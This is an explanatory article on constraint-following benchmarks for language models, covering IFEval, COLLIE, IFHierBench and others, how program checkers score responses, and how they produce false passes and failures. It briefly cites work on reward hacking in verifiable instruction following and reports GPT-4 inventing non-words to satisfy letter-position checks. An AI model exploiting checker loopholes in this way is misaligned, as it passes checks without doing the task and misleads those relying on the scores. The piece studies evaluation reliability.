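# Constraint-following benchmarks for language models and the difficulty of checking text by program

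## What constraint-following benchmarks measure

A constraint-following benchmark tests whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write text that obeys explicit rules. The rules concern form and wording, such as using at most 100 words, no commas, or exactly three paragraphs. A program checks whether the text follows them. Companies publish the scores, as percentages, when they release a model, and some also use such programs in training.

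One prompt in IFEval, the best known of these benchmarks, asks who built the first artificial ice rink, calls for the name, location and year under numbered keys, and ends "Use less than 487 words". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) pairs it with an eleven-word response: "(1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876". The question about the rink is the *request*, the part of the prompt that states what the text is for or about. The 487-word limit is the *constraint*, a rule on the form or wording of the response. The *checker* is a program that counts the words, compares the count with 487 and returns a *verdict*, in this case a pass.

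That procedure checks only the word limit, because nothing else in this prompt counts as a constraint. A response that named the wrong man would pass, and so would 486 words on a topic other than ice rinks. The check also excludes the numbered keys, though they look much like a formatting rule.

The checker compares the response with a short record of the constraint's type and settings, not with the prompt itself. For a blog post of at least 400 words, the record holds the relation "at least" and the number 400. The benchmark's builders store this record alongside the prompt and must make sure that the two match.

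A program's verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false failure* (many papers say "false negative") is a fail for a response that satisfies the constraint. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts part of that line in bold, it adds asterisks, and a program that searches for the exact phrase won't find it. A *false pass* is a pass for a response that violates the constraint. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an IFEval prompt that requires the letter o at least six times but is recorded as "less than 6", so a response with two o's wrongly passes and one with ten wrongly fails.

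False failures and false passes need not be equally common. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, had a human annotator judge 100 cases without seeing the program's verdicts. The annotator disagreed with eight of the program's 47 fails, or about one in six, and with none of its 53 passes. The paper concludes that its published scores are lower bounds, but 53 cases are limited evidence for this. If 5% of the program's passes were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no wrong passes about one time in fifteen.

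### From verdicts to scores

A benchmark has many prompts, and a prompt may carry several constraints, so someone has to choose how to add the verdicts up. Let there be $N$ prompts, let prompt $i$ carry $n_i$ constraints, and let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ passes on constraint $j$ and 0 if it fails. The *constraint-level score* is the share of all individual constraints that the responses satisfy:

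$$\text{constraint-level score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} v_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i}$$

The *prompt-level score* is the share of prompts on which the response satisfies every constraint. The product below is 1 only if all the verdicts in it are 1:

$$\text{prompt-level score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} v_{ij}$$

Here is a benchmark of three prompts and six constraints.

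| Prompt | Constraints | Verdicts | Full success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 100 words | pass | yes |
| B | no commas; exactly three paragraphs | pass, fail | no |
| C | all lowercase; includes "river"; at least four sentences | pass, pass, pass | yes |

With one failed constraint, in B, the constraint-level score is 5/6, or 83%, and the prompt-level score is 2/3, or 67%. If one constraint in C also fails, the scores drop to 4/6 and 1/3. If both failures are in C instead, the constraint-level score is still 4/6, but the prompt-level score is 2/3. The prompt-level score therefore depends on how the failures are distributed across prompts as well as on how many there are. It can even be higher than the constraint-level score. If all three constraints in C fail and none fail in A or B, the model has satisfied half the constraints and two thirds of the prompts.

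In practice, the prompt-level score is usually lower than the constraint-level score. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports both on IFEval for a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model satisfied 647 of 834 constraints (77.6%) and fully satisfied 380 of 541 prompts (70.2%). If the same number of failures had been spread at random, about 371 prompts would be fully satisfied, so the failures were slightly clustered. Of two other versions of the model in the same comparison, one satisfied more constraints (646 against 644), but the other fully satisfied more prompts (379 against 375). Gaps that small, from a single run each, are weak evidence of which version is better, but the reversal is a reason not to treat either score as the definitive ranking.

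Constraints in the same prompt are checked against the same response, so their verdicts may not be independent. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of ready-to-run tests, groups verdicts by prompt when it computes standard errors for the constraint-level score. Treating the 834 verdicts as independent trials could overstate the score's precision.

### Why researchers wanted a program

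People can rate whether a response follows an instruction, but Zhou and colleagues object that this is slow and expensive, and that a second group of raters may not reproduce the first group's results. A cheaper alternative is a *model judge*, a language model that reads the response and decides whether it meets a requirement. The score then depends on the judge's accuracy, and the judge may be biased or unable to tell. Neither method works for instructions that have no fixed standard, such as Zhou and colleagues' example "write with a funny tone".

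Some constraint-following benchmarks include only instructions that a simple program can check. Scoring then takes very little work, and anyone who runs the same program on the same responses gets the same answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) still gives scale and reproducibility as reasons for checking by program.

A more recent reason is that model judges go out of service. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) evaluates models on seven benchmarks. Three of them, including IFEval, come with official checking scripts, which the paper runs unchanged. The other four rely on a model judge, and for three of those OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 that the benchmark specified. The paper therefore had to use a newer model, which makes its scores hard to compare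 with those in the original papers. It also had to discard any response for which the judge's output was unreadable three times in a row.

A reproducible check can still be wrong. A program that miscounts will miscount the same way on every run, so CAPITU's eight false failures would recur until someone fixed the code.

### IFEval, the founding design

Zhou and colleagues at Google released IFEval in November 2023. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark, calls it the first to make instruction following measurable. That is a slight overstatement, since the chronological survey of 36 benchmarks by Dong and colleagues lists COLLIE, a grammar for building checkable constraints, first. But most later work copies or disputes IFEval's template, which consists of a fixed list of constraint types, a checker for each, and ordinary-looking prompts that contain them. Zhou and colleagues chose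 25 types they considered easy to verify or common in real use.

| Group | Constraint types |
|---|---|
| Keywords | include given words; use a word a set number of times; avoid given words; use a letter a set number of times |
| Language | write the entire response in a given language |
| Length | number of paragraphs; number of words; number of sentences; number of paragraphs, with a given first word in one of them |
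| Content | a postscript; a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets |
| Format | number of bullet points; a title in double angle brackets; one answer from a fixed list; a minimum number of highlighted passages; number of marked sections; everything in JSON, a notation for structured data |
| Combination | repeat the request before answering; give two responses with six asterisks between them |
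| Letter case | all capitals; all lowercase; number of words in all capitals |
| Start and end | a fixed closing phrase; double quotation marks around the whole response |
| Punctuation | no commas |

Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with simply adding a few constraints from such a list to a request like "write an essay". Constraints picked at random can conflict, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every prompt uses the same wording, a model may do well because it has learned that wording, not because it can follow the rule.

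The researchers built the prompts in four steps. They first appended one to three random constraints to each request. They then used a language model, given a few worked examples, to find and remove illogical combinations, and rephrased the remaining prompts in a similar way. Finally, they read and edited the results one by one. The numbers vary along with the wording, so one prompt may ask for 450 to 500 words and another for 350 to 400.

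The finished set has 541 prompts. *M-IFEval* (2025), which extends the design to Spanish, French and Japanese, reports that 305 of them have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, for a total of the 834 constraints above. Some types are much more common than others. For example, 52 prompts limit the number of words, but only 24 ask for two responses. When a paper breaks IFEval down by type, a single response therefore moves the result for "two responses" by about four percentage points.

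Reading every prompt by hand did not catch every error. Dong and colleagues, drawing on their own review and user reports, found a prompt that tells the model to repeat a sentence containing commas but also forbids commas, so no response can satisfy it. Another prompt requires the "#" character at least four times, but the original checker could count only the letters a to z. Dong and colleagues describe the number of such cases as small.

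Zhou and colleagues concede that "very few instructions are 100% verifiable objectively and automatically", because there are always edge cases, and the line about the cake is their own example. This is an odd admission in the founding paper of a field that calls its rules "verifiable instructions", and much of the later work on checkers tries to address the problem.

In the first results, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts and 83.6% of constraints overall. Google's PaLM 2 Small scored 43.1% and 55.8% on the same measures. By the end of 2025, Dong and colleagues had measured GPT-5 at 95.9% of prompts. When scores are this high, a few faulty prompts or checkers can account for a good part of the difference between two strong models.

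### Who relies on the scores

Developers put these scores in the reports that accompany new models, usually beside results for mathematics and programming. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, lists a prompt-level score of 72.58% on IFBench, a successor to IFEval with new constraint types. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives results on the same benchmark before and after training, but as a share of constraints. The figures in the two reports are therefore not directly comparable.

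Public leaderboards also use the benchmarks, though less prominently than before. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, dropped IFBench from its main index in June 2026 because the best models' scores no longer differed enough, but it still tests new models on the benchmark. Each model answers 294 questions five times, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

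Constraint-following benchmarks may now be used most heavily in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model produces responses, a program checks them, and training makes the kinds of response that passed more likely. A benchmark's checker can do this with little change. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers separate training from testing. They use IFEval's 25 constraint types as a baseline test, 29 others from a companion set named IFTrain for training, and 58 more from IFBench to test whether the skill carries over to constraints the model wasn't trained on.

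*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), another NVIDIA report, describes training a specialist model in this way and then using it to teach the main one. Some of the specialist's rewards came from programs and some from model judges. NVIDIA also mixed in training on human preferences to keep the model from overfitting to the checks. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes building a model for a company's internal use, reports a sharp gain on its in-house strict measure of instruction following and a smaller gain on its loose measure. It also reports that the checker's reward does not directly improve how well the model follows instructions about tone, role or prohibited meanings.

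A bad checker does more harm in training than in a benchmark, where a false failure takes a fraction of a point off a score. In training, a false failure discourages a correct response, and a false pass rewards a wrong one.

### Four decisions inside every check

Another IFEval prompt is a riddle in two parts, about something people catch but never throw and something they throw but never catch. The whole response has to stay under 20 words and include a title in double angle brackets. Suppose a model opens with "Sure, here it is:", gives the title "What to Catch and Throw" in the required brackets, and answers, "You can catch a cold; you can throw a get-together."

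Whoever writes the checker must decide which parts of a response to check. For example, a response might have 19 words with its opening line and 15 without it. IFEval's strict score is based on the response as written, while its loose score also counts a pass on any of several cleaned-up versions.

The program then has to divide the text into units, such as words. The full response has 19 words and passes if "get-together" counts as one word, but has 20 and fails if it counts as two.

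Whoever writes the checker also has to decide what the rule means. A checker that counts any text in double angle brackets as a title would accept a reply with only its last word in brackets, even though titles normally go at the top. Other prompts ask for "around" a certain number of words, and a program cannot check that until someone chooses how far off a reply can be.

The verdicts can be combined at constraint level or at prompt level. If the riddle response fails on length and passes on the title, it earns one point out of two at constraint level and none at prompt level, where a response must meet every constraint. Reports differ in which figure they call the IFEval score. According to Dong and colleagues, the reported score for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 is the strict prompt-level one. Inspect Evals averages the strict and loose versions of both scores, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning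 Data?* (2026) does the same and calls it the standard protocol. GPT-4's responses from 2023 get 76.9% by the strict prompt-level score and 81.3% by the average.

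## Defining constraints on words, sentences, paragraphs and passages

Every constraint type added to IFEval needs a new hand-written checker, and so does a rule that combines two existing types, such as a word limit for every sentence. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton University, avoids much of that work with a small formal language. A few symbols combine into many constraints, and software turns each combination into an English instruction and a check.

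### COLLIE's grammar

The design rests on two observations. A rule about text concerns a particular *level* of it, such as characters, words or sentences, and it usually fixes either how many units there are or what stands at a given position. Yao and colleagues express this as a grammar, a set of rules for forming valid expressions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S &\to (\mathrm{level}(\xi)=\ell)\wedge M\\
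M &\to C \;\mid\; C\wedge M \;\mid\; C\vee M\\
C &\to \mathrm{count}(T,\ell,v_{\mathrm{str}}\mid\ell')\oplus v_{\mathrm{num}} \;\mid\; \mathrm{pos}(T,\ell,v_{\mathrm{num}})\circ v_{\mathrm{str}}\\
T &\to \xi \;\mid\; \mathrm{pos}(T,\ell,v_{\mathrm{num}})\\
\ell &\to \text{char}\mid\text{word}\mid\text{sentence}\mid\text{paragraph}\mid\text{passage}
\end{aligned}
$$

An arrow means "can take the form", and a vertical bar separates alternatives. $\xi$ (xi) stands for the model's response. The top line defines a full specification $S$, which requires the response to be a text of level $\ell$, such as a paragraph, and to satisfy $M$. $M$ is either a single constraint $C$ or several joined by $\wedge$ ("and") or $\vee$ ("or").

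A *count constraint* compares a number of units with a target $v_{\mathrm{num}}$, using a relation $\oplus$ that can be any of $=, \neq, <, >, \leq, \geq$. If the third slot holds a string, the constraint applies to how often that string occurs, so $\mathrm{count}(T, \text{word}, \text{'happy'}) \leq 3$ allows "happy" at most three times. Replacing "≤ 3" with "> 0" requires the word to appear. If the third slot holds a second level, the constraint applies to every unit of that level. For example, $\mathrm{count}(T, \text{char}, \text{sentence}) = 50$ requires every sentence to have exactly 50 characters.

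A *position constraint* requires or forbids a particular unit at a given position. For example, $\mathrm{pos}(T, \text{word}, 3) = \text{'happy'}$ requires the third word to be "happy". Negative numbers count from the end, so $-1$ is the last unit. Here the relation $\circ$ can only be $=$ or $\neq$.

The line for $T$, the text under examination, allows nesting. $T$ can be the whole response or a piece that another position expression picks out. The last sentence of the third paragraph is

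$$\mathrm{pos}(\mathrm{pos}(\xi, \text{paragraph}, 3), \text{sentence}, -1)$$

and one reads it from the inside out: take the response, go to its third paragraph, then take the final sentence there. Setting the expression equal to a string dictates how the third paragraph must end. A careful builder would also require at least three paragraphs, because otherwise the expression may refer to nothing.

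From this grammar the researchers made a dataset, COLLIE-v1, with 13 *constraint structures*. A structure is a constraint with its target values left blank.

| Level of the response | Constraint structures |
|---|---|
| Word | minimum length; exact length with letters fixed at three positions; maximum length with a fixed last letter |
| Sentence | exact number of characters; exact number of words with words fixed at three positions; minimum number of words with a limit on word length; three required words |
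| Paragraph | a fixed first word in every sentence; minimum number of sentences with three banned words; exact number of sentences with a range of words in each; minimum number of sentences with a minimum of words in each; exact number of sentences with a fixed last word in each |
| Passage | exact number of paragraphs with a fixed last sentence in each |

All 13 join their parts with "and". The grammar also permits "or", as in requiring a sentence to end in either "math" or "rock", but the dataset has no constraints of this kind.

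### From specification to verdict

Take the structure with a range of words in each sentence, and fill in 4, 10 and 15:

$$\mathrm{count}(\xi, \text{sentence}, \text{paragraph}) = 4 \;\wedge\; \mathrm{count}(\xi, \text{word}, \text{sentence}) \geq 10 \;\wedge\; \mathrm{count}(\xi, \text{word}, \text{sentence}) \leq 15$$

In English, this is "Generate a paragraph with exactly 4 sentences, each with between 10 and 15 words." The software produces a stiffer version by rule, translating each part separately and listing the results under "Please generate a paragraph". COLLIE prompts consist only of constraints, with no topic or real request, so the model can write about any subject.

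Suppose a model answers: "The Moon pulls on the oceans and raises a bulge of water. As the Earth turns, each coast passes through that bulge every day. Most places therefore see two high tides and two low ones. The Sun also plays a part in this." The checker splits the paragraph into sentences and counts the words in each, getting 12, 12, 11 and 8.

| Part of the specification | Measured | Result |
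|---|---|---|
| exactly 4 sentences | 4 | true |
| at least 10 words in every sentence | shortest has 8 | false |
| at most 15 words in every sentence | longest has 12 | true |

One part of the conjunction is false, so the response fails. Changing the last sentence to "The Sun has a weaker pull, which strengthens or dampens the effect" raises its word count to 12, and the paragraph passes. COLLIE returns one result for the whole specification, whereas IFEval would return three. COLLIE's success rate is therefore a prompt-level score.

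The formal version removes some ambiguity from the English, but only if the two match. In one example in Yao and colleagues' paper, the instruction is for words of "less than six characters", but the formula has $\leq 6$. A sentence containing "bridge" would break the instruction and satisfy the formula. The released prompts use "at most" for this structure, so the slip probably affected only the paper. Dong and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in IFEval's records.

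### Taking target values from existing text

A builder still has to choose the numbers and words, and arbitrary choices can produce bad constraints. Some can't be met, such as Yao and colleagues' example of a two-word sentence that begins with "The". Others can be met but are absurd, such as a sentence of 1,928 words.

The researchers started with text that people had already written, sampling 300 documents from each of three collections: English Wikipedia, news articles from 2017 to 2019, and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. Software split each document into sentences, paragraphs and longer passages, and removed web addresses, captions, copyright notices and other unwanted text. It then measured each remaining piece and used the measurements as targets. For the single-word tasks, it went through an English word list.

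For example, a Wikipedia paragraph about a greyhound track in Dundalk has three sentences of 17, 17 and 15 words. The prompt made from it requires exactly three sentences of 15 to 17 words each. The dataset keeps the original paragraph as proof that an answer exists. Banned words can't be measured from the text in this way, so the software checks a short list of candidates, such as "the", "and" and "of", and keeps those the text lacks.

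The researchers kept up to 100 targets for each structure and collection, and read five from each batch. If they saw a systematic problem, they changed the filters and ran the extraction again.

Taking constraints from existing text, rather than drawing numbers at random, gives targets with roughly the spread of ordinary prose. Constraints taken from the same text also cannot contradict each other, because that text meets them all.

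### Where the parser and a reader disagree

COLLIE guarantees only that at least one text passes its own parser, the code that divides text into units. A person who read the instruction might not accept that text.

Yao and colleagues split text into sentences with the sentence tokenizer from NLTK, a widely used Python library, but they do not name a tool for splitting text into words. According to the documentation for their *COLLIE* software, the user defines a constraint once, extracts examples that satisfy it, and then checks responses against it. This suggests that extraction and checking share their word-splitting code. If so, both will split words the same way, even where the result is odd.

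One item in the released data comes from an Anthony Trollope story and requires three sentences of 11 to 16 words each. Trollope's third sentence is: "I am afraid you are very tired," said Sophonisba. That is nine words, and it reaches the recorded minimum of 11 only if each quotation mark counts as a word. So the paragraph that is supposed to prove the task possible breaks the instruction as almost anyone would understand it.

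The count is further off in a news item that requires exactly 15 words, with "last" as the fourth. Its source is this sentence: “Just from last year winning it, that’s motivation enough,” she said. A reader would count 11 words, with "last" as the third. The parser counts 15 because it includes both quotation marks and splits "that’s" into three pieces, one of them the apostrophe. It doesn't count commas or full stops. Among the first few dozen items in a public copy of the data, six set an exact number of words in this way, and in four of them the stated number is higher than a reader's count.

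A model can still complete these tasks, for example by writing 15 plain words with no quotation marks or apostrophes, for which a reader and the parser give the same result. But a model that returned Trollope's paragraph would wrongly pass, and one that put quoted speech in an otherwise correct 16-word sentence would wrongly fail.

Some of the source text is also hard to call "natural". One example sentence is a photo caption with no verb, and one passage is a weather forecast in which all three paragraphs must end with "Light winds". A paragraph from a novel by Joseph Conrad and Ford Madox Ford is recorded as five sentences, but it has five complete sentences and a sixth that breaks off at a comma. The researchers acknowledge that automated filtering leaves artifacts like these.

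### COLLIE scores since 2023

The conference version of *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments from July 2023 on five models. GPT-4 did best, satisfying 50.9% of the specifications on average, more than twice the rate of any non-OpenAI model.

The position of a required word or letter made a large difference. GPT-4 succeeded every time when each sentence had to begin with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the word had to come at the end. None of the models did well with words or letters fixed at arbitrary places in the middle. A likely reason is that models write from left to right, so they can place a first word immediately but have to make the whole sentence lead to a required last word. Exact counts were harder than ranges, which were harder than a single upper or lower limit. The four-sentence paragraph in the worked example has a type of structure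 on which all five models failed most of the time.

Yao and colleagues also gave GPT-4 automatic feedback that compared the required count with the actual one. Its success rate rose by about 20% and then levelled off at 66%, even after three rounds. GPT-4 did about as well without feedback when it had five independent attempts and only one had to succeed. The feedback therefore seems to have helped little more than extra attempts would have.

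Those limits date from 2023. LLM Stats' *COLLIE* leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 99.0%, o3-mini at 98.7% and o3 at 98.4%, all models that OpenAI released in 2025. These scores are too close for the test to rank the leading models. They also suggest that the parser's treatment of punctuation rarely hurts strong models, perhaps because they answer such prompts in plain sentences. Still, parser errors could account for a fair number of the remaining 1% of failures.

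It is unclear how many responses that 1% represents. The 2023 preprint and the published version of Yao and colleagues' *COLLIE* (2024) both give the dataset's size as 2,080 constraints in the abstract and 1,132 in the conclusion. In an online index of machine-learning papers, the abstract also gives 1,132. Repeated prompts don't explain the gap, since removing them from the larger set would still leave 1,435. Most likely, the researchers changed the dataset between drafts and didn't update every mention of its size. Comparing COLLIE scores therefore requires checking which set each one comes from.

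### Constraints that conflict

When a benchmark draws its constraints from a list, as IFEval does, there is no existing text to prove that a combination can be met. Conflicts between constraints then have to be found in some other way, and some are harder to find than others.

A text can't be both all capitals and all lowercase, so a table of forbidden pairs is enough to keep those two constraints apart. Other pairs conflict only for certain values. For example, requiring the word "telephone" conflicts with a ban on the letter e but not with a ban on z. A program has to compare the values to detect such conflicts.

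Checking whether length constraints are compatible requires arithmetic, and comparing them only in pairs can miss a conflict. For example, a passage might need at least four sentences, at least 15 words in every sentence, and fewer than 50 words in total. It can satisfy any two of these rules but not all three, because four sentences of 15 words already make 60 words.

Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, handle such cases by keeping a lowest and highest possible value for the number of characters $C$, words $W$, sentences $S$ and paragraphs $P$. Each constraint narrows a range. Suppose a headline may have at most 60 characters and must include "report" and "policy". The two words and the space between them take up 13 characters, so the range for $C$ is 13 to 60. The program also assumes that text has ordinary proportions:

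$$1 \le S/P \le 8, \qquad 3 \le W/S \le 40, \qquad 3 \le C/W \le 8$$

The program uses these ratios to convert a limit on one unit into limits on the others. It repeats the process until the limits stop changing, and rejects the combination if any minimum exceeds its maximum.

Zhou and colleagues used five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words to illustrate a conflict, but the method accepts this pair. It assumes that each paragraph has at least one sentence and each sentence has at least three words, so five paragraphs need at least 15 words. A model could meet both constraints by writing five three-word paragraphs. The program would reject seven paragraphs with the same word limit because it assumes they need at least 21 words, yet seven paragraphs that each read "I sit." total only 14. The assumed proportions therefore exclude some tasks that a model could complete. This does little harm,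 since the program can draw another combination. Accepting an impossible combination is worse, because every model will fail it.

As the number of constraints grows, most random combinations soon contain conflicts. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) introduces Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark that puts between one and 12 constraints in a prompt, from a pool of 36 types. Its compatibility checker uses forbidden pairs, arithmetic on the settings, and rules that work out what one constraint implies for others. It rejects about 32% of random sets of four constraints and about 98% of random sets of 12. Of roughly 1.25 billion possible sets of 12 types, about 24 million are compatible.

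Most of that increase comes from the growth in the number of pairs. Four constraints form six pairs and 12 form 66. If 68% of sets of four survive, and each pair has the same independent chance of a conflict, then about $0.68^{11}$, or 1.4%, of sets of 12 should survive. The actual figure is about 1.9%.

The rejections also give long prompts a narrower mix of constraint types than short ones, because a constraint that conflicts with many others will seldom appear in a set of 12. Vasileva tried to limit this by screening out candidates that fix several properties of a text at once, such as the number of sentences, the number of words and their order. She also compared how hard the surviving constraints are when each is given to a model alone, and found no significant difference between those in short and long prompts. It is therefore unlikely that long prompts score lower merely because their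 constraints are harder, but their mix of types is still narrower.

Constraints can also clash with the request. An illustrative prompt in the same paper asks for a short essay about renewable energy without the letter e, which rules out "energy" and "the". It also requires three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The constraints are consistent with one another and a patient writer could meet them, but the topic makes them much harder to follow. In IFEval's faulty no-commas prompt, the sentence to be repeated made the rule impossible to follow, a conflict that a table of constraint types would not have shown.

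Impossible prompts are useful if the builder labels them, because they show which rule a model breaks when it can't follow both. Vasileva includes 444, each with a pair of rules that provably can't both hold, such as banning the letter e and requiring the word "telephone". Some prompts place the pair among four to eight constraints to test whether models still detect the contradiction. Impossible prompts must be excluded from the main score, since the best possible prompt-level result on them is zero. Of the paper's 369,753 individual checks, 55,645 belong to impossible prompts, and Vasileva computes the model rankings from the other 314,108.

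### Puzzles with several right answers

Some constraints, like crossword clues, leave few possible answers. One COLLIE prompt requires a 12-letter word whose fourth letter is l, eighth is i and eleventh is t. The example stored with the prompt is "malleability", but "collectivity" also fits. COLLIE's checker accepts both because it tests the length and the three letters. A checker that compared responses with the stored example would reject "collectivity".

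The recorded constraint also accepts "xxxlxxxixxtx", because it doesn't test whether the string is a word, even though the instruction asks for one. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 invented words such as "coordinasor" to get its letters into the right places. A builder can add a dictionary check, but it will wrongly reject rare words that the dictionary lacks.

The same principle applies to puzzles that are less obviously about wording. Constraint Saturation Evaluation includes logic grids, in which the solver uses clues to work out which items belong together. If the clues allow more than one arrangement, a checker with a single answer key will fail some correct solutions. The builder must either prove that the solution is unique or write a checker that tests the response against each clue.

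### Rules that apply to part of a text

COLLIE's grammar allows a rule to apply to one part of a text, but the rule must identify that part by its numbered position. People more often refer to parts by name. For example, someone might ask for a report with one sentence under the heading "Highlights" that includes the term "YoY" (year on year). A checker that searches the whole response for "YoY" will pass a report that uses the term elsewhere and has no "Highlights" section.

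IFHierBench has 600 prompts with rules of this kind. COLLIE also checks nested parts of a text purely by program, and its position expressions nest to any depth. Mao and Chen leave COLLIE out of their comparison and call IFHierBench the only benchmark that does such checks. IFHierBench adds named parts, such as a section under a heading or a value in a JSON object, and a format that can change from one level to the next.

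Each prompt starts as a tree. In one example, a news brief must be a JSON object with two entries, "headline" and "bullets". The headline must include "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters. The bullets must be a list of three items with at most 15 words each. The checker follows the same tree. It first reads the response as JSON and confirms that both entries exist. It then tests the headline on its own, counts the items in the list, and counts the words in each item.

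A prompt's *depth* is its number of levels below the whole response, and the benchmark has 150 prompts at each depth from 0 to 3. One depth-0 prompt is for a poem about a curious cat, all in lowercase. One depth-1 prompt is for a rap about an abyss, with a heading "Imagery" and the section under it in capitals. At depth 3 the combinations can be bizarre. One prompt is for a riddle about a key, written as a JSON object whose "target_audience" entry contains an entry "Sources", which must be a list of three different items with the second in lowercase. A program can check this structure, which is valid but has nothing to do with riddles.

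Nested instructions do occur in real software. Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompt templates from public code on GitHub and found 606 that specify an output format, of which 411 have at least one nested level. Most of the nesting is shallow. Only 25 of the 1,232 templates (2%) go to depth 3 or beyond, compared with a quarter of the benchmark.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | All prompts |
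|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 15.5% |

These are prompt-level scores for four of the seven models in the paper. The last column depends heavily on the equal split between depths. With the proportions found on GitHub, GPT-5.5's overall score would be about 73% instead of 53.7%.

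Mao and Chen attribute the sharp drop between depth 0 and depth 1 to nesting, which they think is rare in training data. But deeper prompts also have more constraints. We can estimate how many more from the paper's constraint-level scores, because the overall score is an average weighted by the number of constraints at each depth. The scores for all seven models are consistent with depth-1 prompts having about three times as many constraints as depth-0 prompts, and depth-3 prompts about six times as many. Even a model that followed nested constraints as reliably as others would therefore fully satisfy fewer prompts at depth 3. A fairer test would vary the depth while keeping the number of constraints fixed.

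The constraint-level scores avoid part of this problem but have another. If the checker can't find a part of the response, it marks every rule for that part as failed, even if the text follows it. GPT-5.5's constraint-level score falls from 95.2% at depth 0 to 59.8% at depth 1, and some of those failures may be rules the checker never tested. The effect is so strong for Gemini 3 Flash that its overall constraint-level score (24.1%) is lower than its prompt-level score (33.2%).

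A small error near the top of the tree can therefore make many of the checks below it fail. In the news-brief example, the first step parses the entire response as JSON. If a model wrote a correct object but put "Here is your news brief:" in front of it, that step would fail, and so would the checks on the headline and all three bullets.

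## Finding the part of the output to check

A person would skip the introductory line in the news-brief example and find nothing wrong with the rest. Models often greet the user, offer further help, put words in bold, or explain how they met the constraints. An essay that avoids the letter "j" can fail because of a closing note that says it avoids the letter "j". Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at much greater length than the answer.

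A benchmark's builder can check the model's entire output, use a program to remove text it recognises as an addition to the answer, or ask the model to put its answer between tags and then check only the tagged text.

### IFEval's strict and loose scores

IFEval's *strict score* uses the response exactly as the model returned it, which many of the constraints require. Some require the "entire response" to be in lowercase or free of commas, and another requires a closing phrase with no words after it. A model that opens with "Sure, here it is:" would break either the lowercase rule or the comma rule, because the opening contains a capital letter and a comma.

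Zhou and colleagues were also concerned about false failures, such as the email that failed because its line about the cake was partly in bold. They therefore added a *loose score*, which uses three transformations:

1. Remove the asterisks that mark bold and italic text in Markdown, the plain-text notation that chat programs turn into formatting.
2. Remove the first line, in case it is an opening such as "Sure, here it is:".
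3. Remove the last line, in case it is a closing such as "Hope it helps."

The program can apply or skip each transformation, which gives $2^3 = 8$ versions of the response, including the original. One pass is enough. If $T_1, \dots, T_8$ are the eight combinations, $r$ is the response and $v$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

$$v_{\text{loose}}(r) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v(T_t(r))$$

Because the original is one of the eight, the loose score can never be lower than the strict one. These are the prompt-level results from 2023:

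| Model | Strict | Loose | Prompts gained, out of 541 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 13 |
| PaLM 2 Small | 43.07% | 46.95% | 21 |

The gains show how many results depended on asterisks or on the first and last lines. Zhou and colleagues warn that some of the new passes were probably incorrect, and the gains don't show how many.

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of tides in at most 100 words, and the response has 112. Its first line has 15 words: "Tides are the regular rise and fall of the sea, caused mainly by the Moon." If the checking program removes that line, 97 words remain and the response passes. This is a false pass, because the program has discarded part of the explanation. The pass would be easier to defend if the first line were a 15-word greeting, but the program can't distinguish a greeting from part of the explanation.

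The error can be much larger than 12 words. Google Research's published code for IFEval treats everything up to the next line break as one line, so a line may be a whole paragraph. If a response has three paragraphs of 60 words each, removing the first and last lines leaves 60 words, and the 180-word response passes a 100-word limit. Deleting text never helps a response reach a minimum, so these errors favour models that write too much over those that write too little.

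The code also tests each constraint separately. Suppose the prompt about tides also requires a title in double angle brackets, and the model puts it in the first line. The full response passes the title check, and the shortened one passes the length check. The prompt then counts as fully satisfied, although no single version meets both constraints.

A comment in the code calls the loose score an upper bound, but that is true only for the additions that the program removes. The program doesn't remove underscores, which Markdown also allows for bold. If the model had used them in the line about the cake, the email would have failed on both scores.

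Later benchmarks kept the method. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, computes both scores in much the same way. Liquid AI's *ifbench latest*, which describes how that model developer runs the benchmark, specifies the loose score.

### Removing the reasoning

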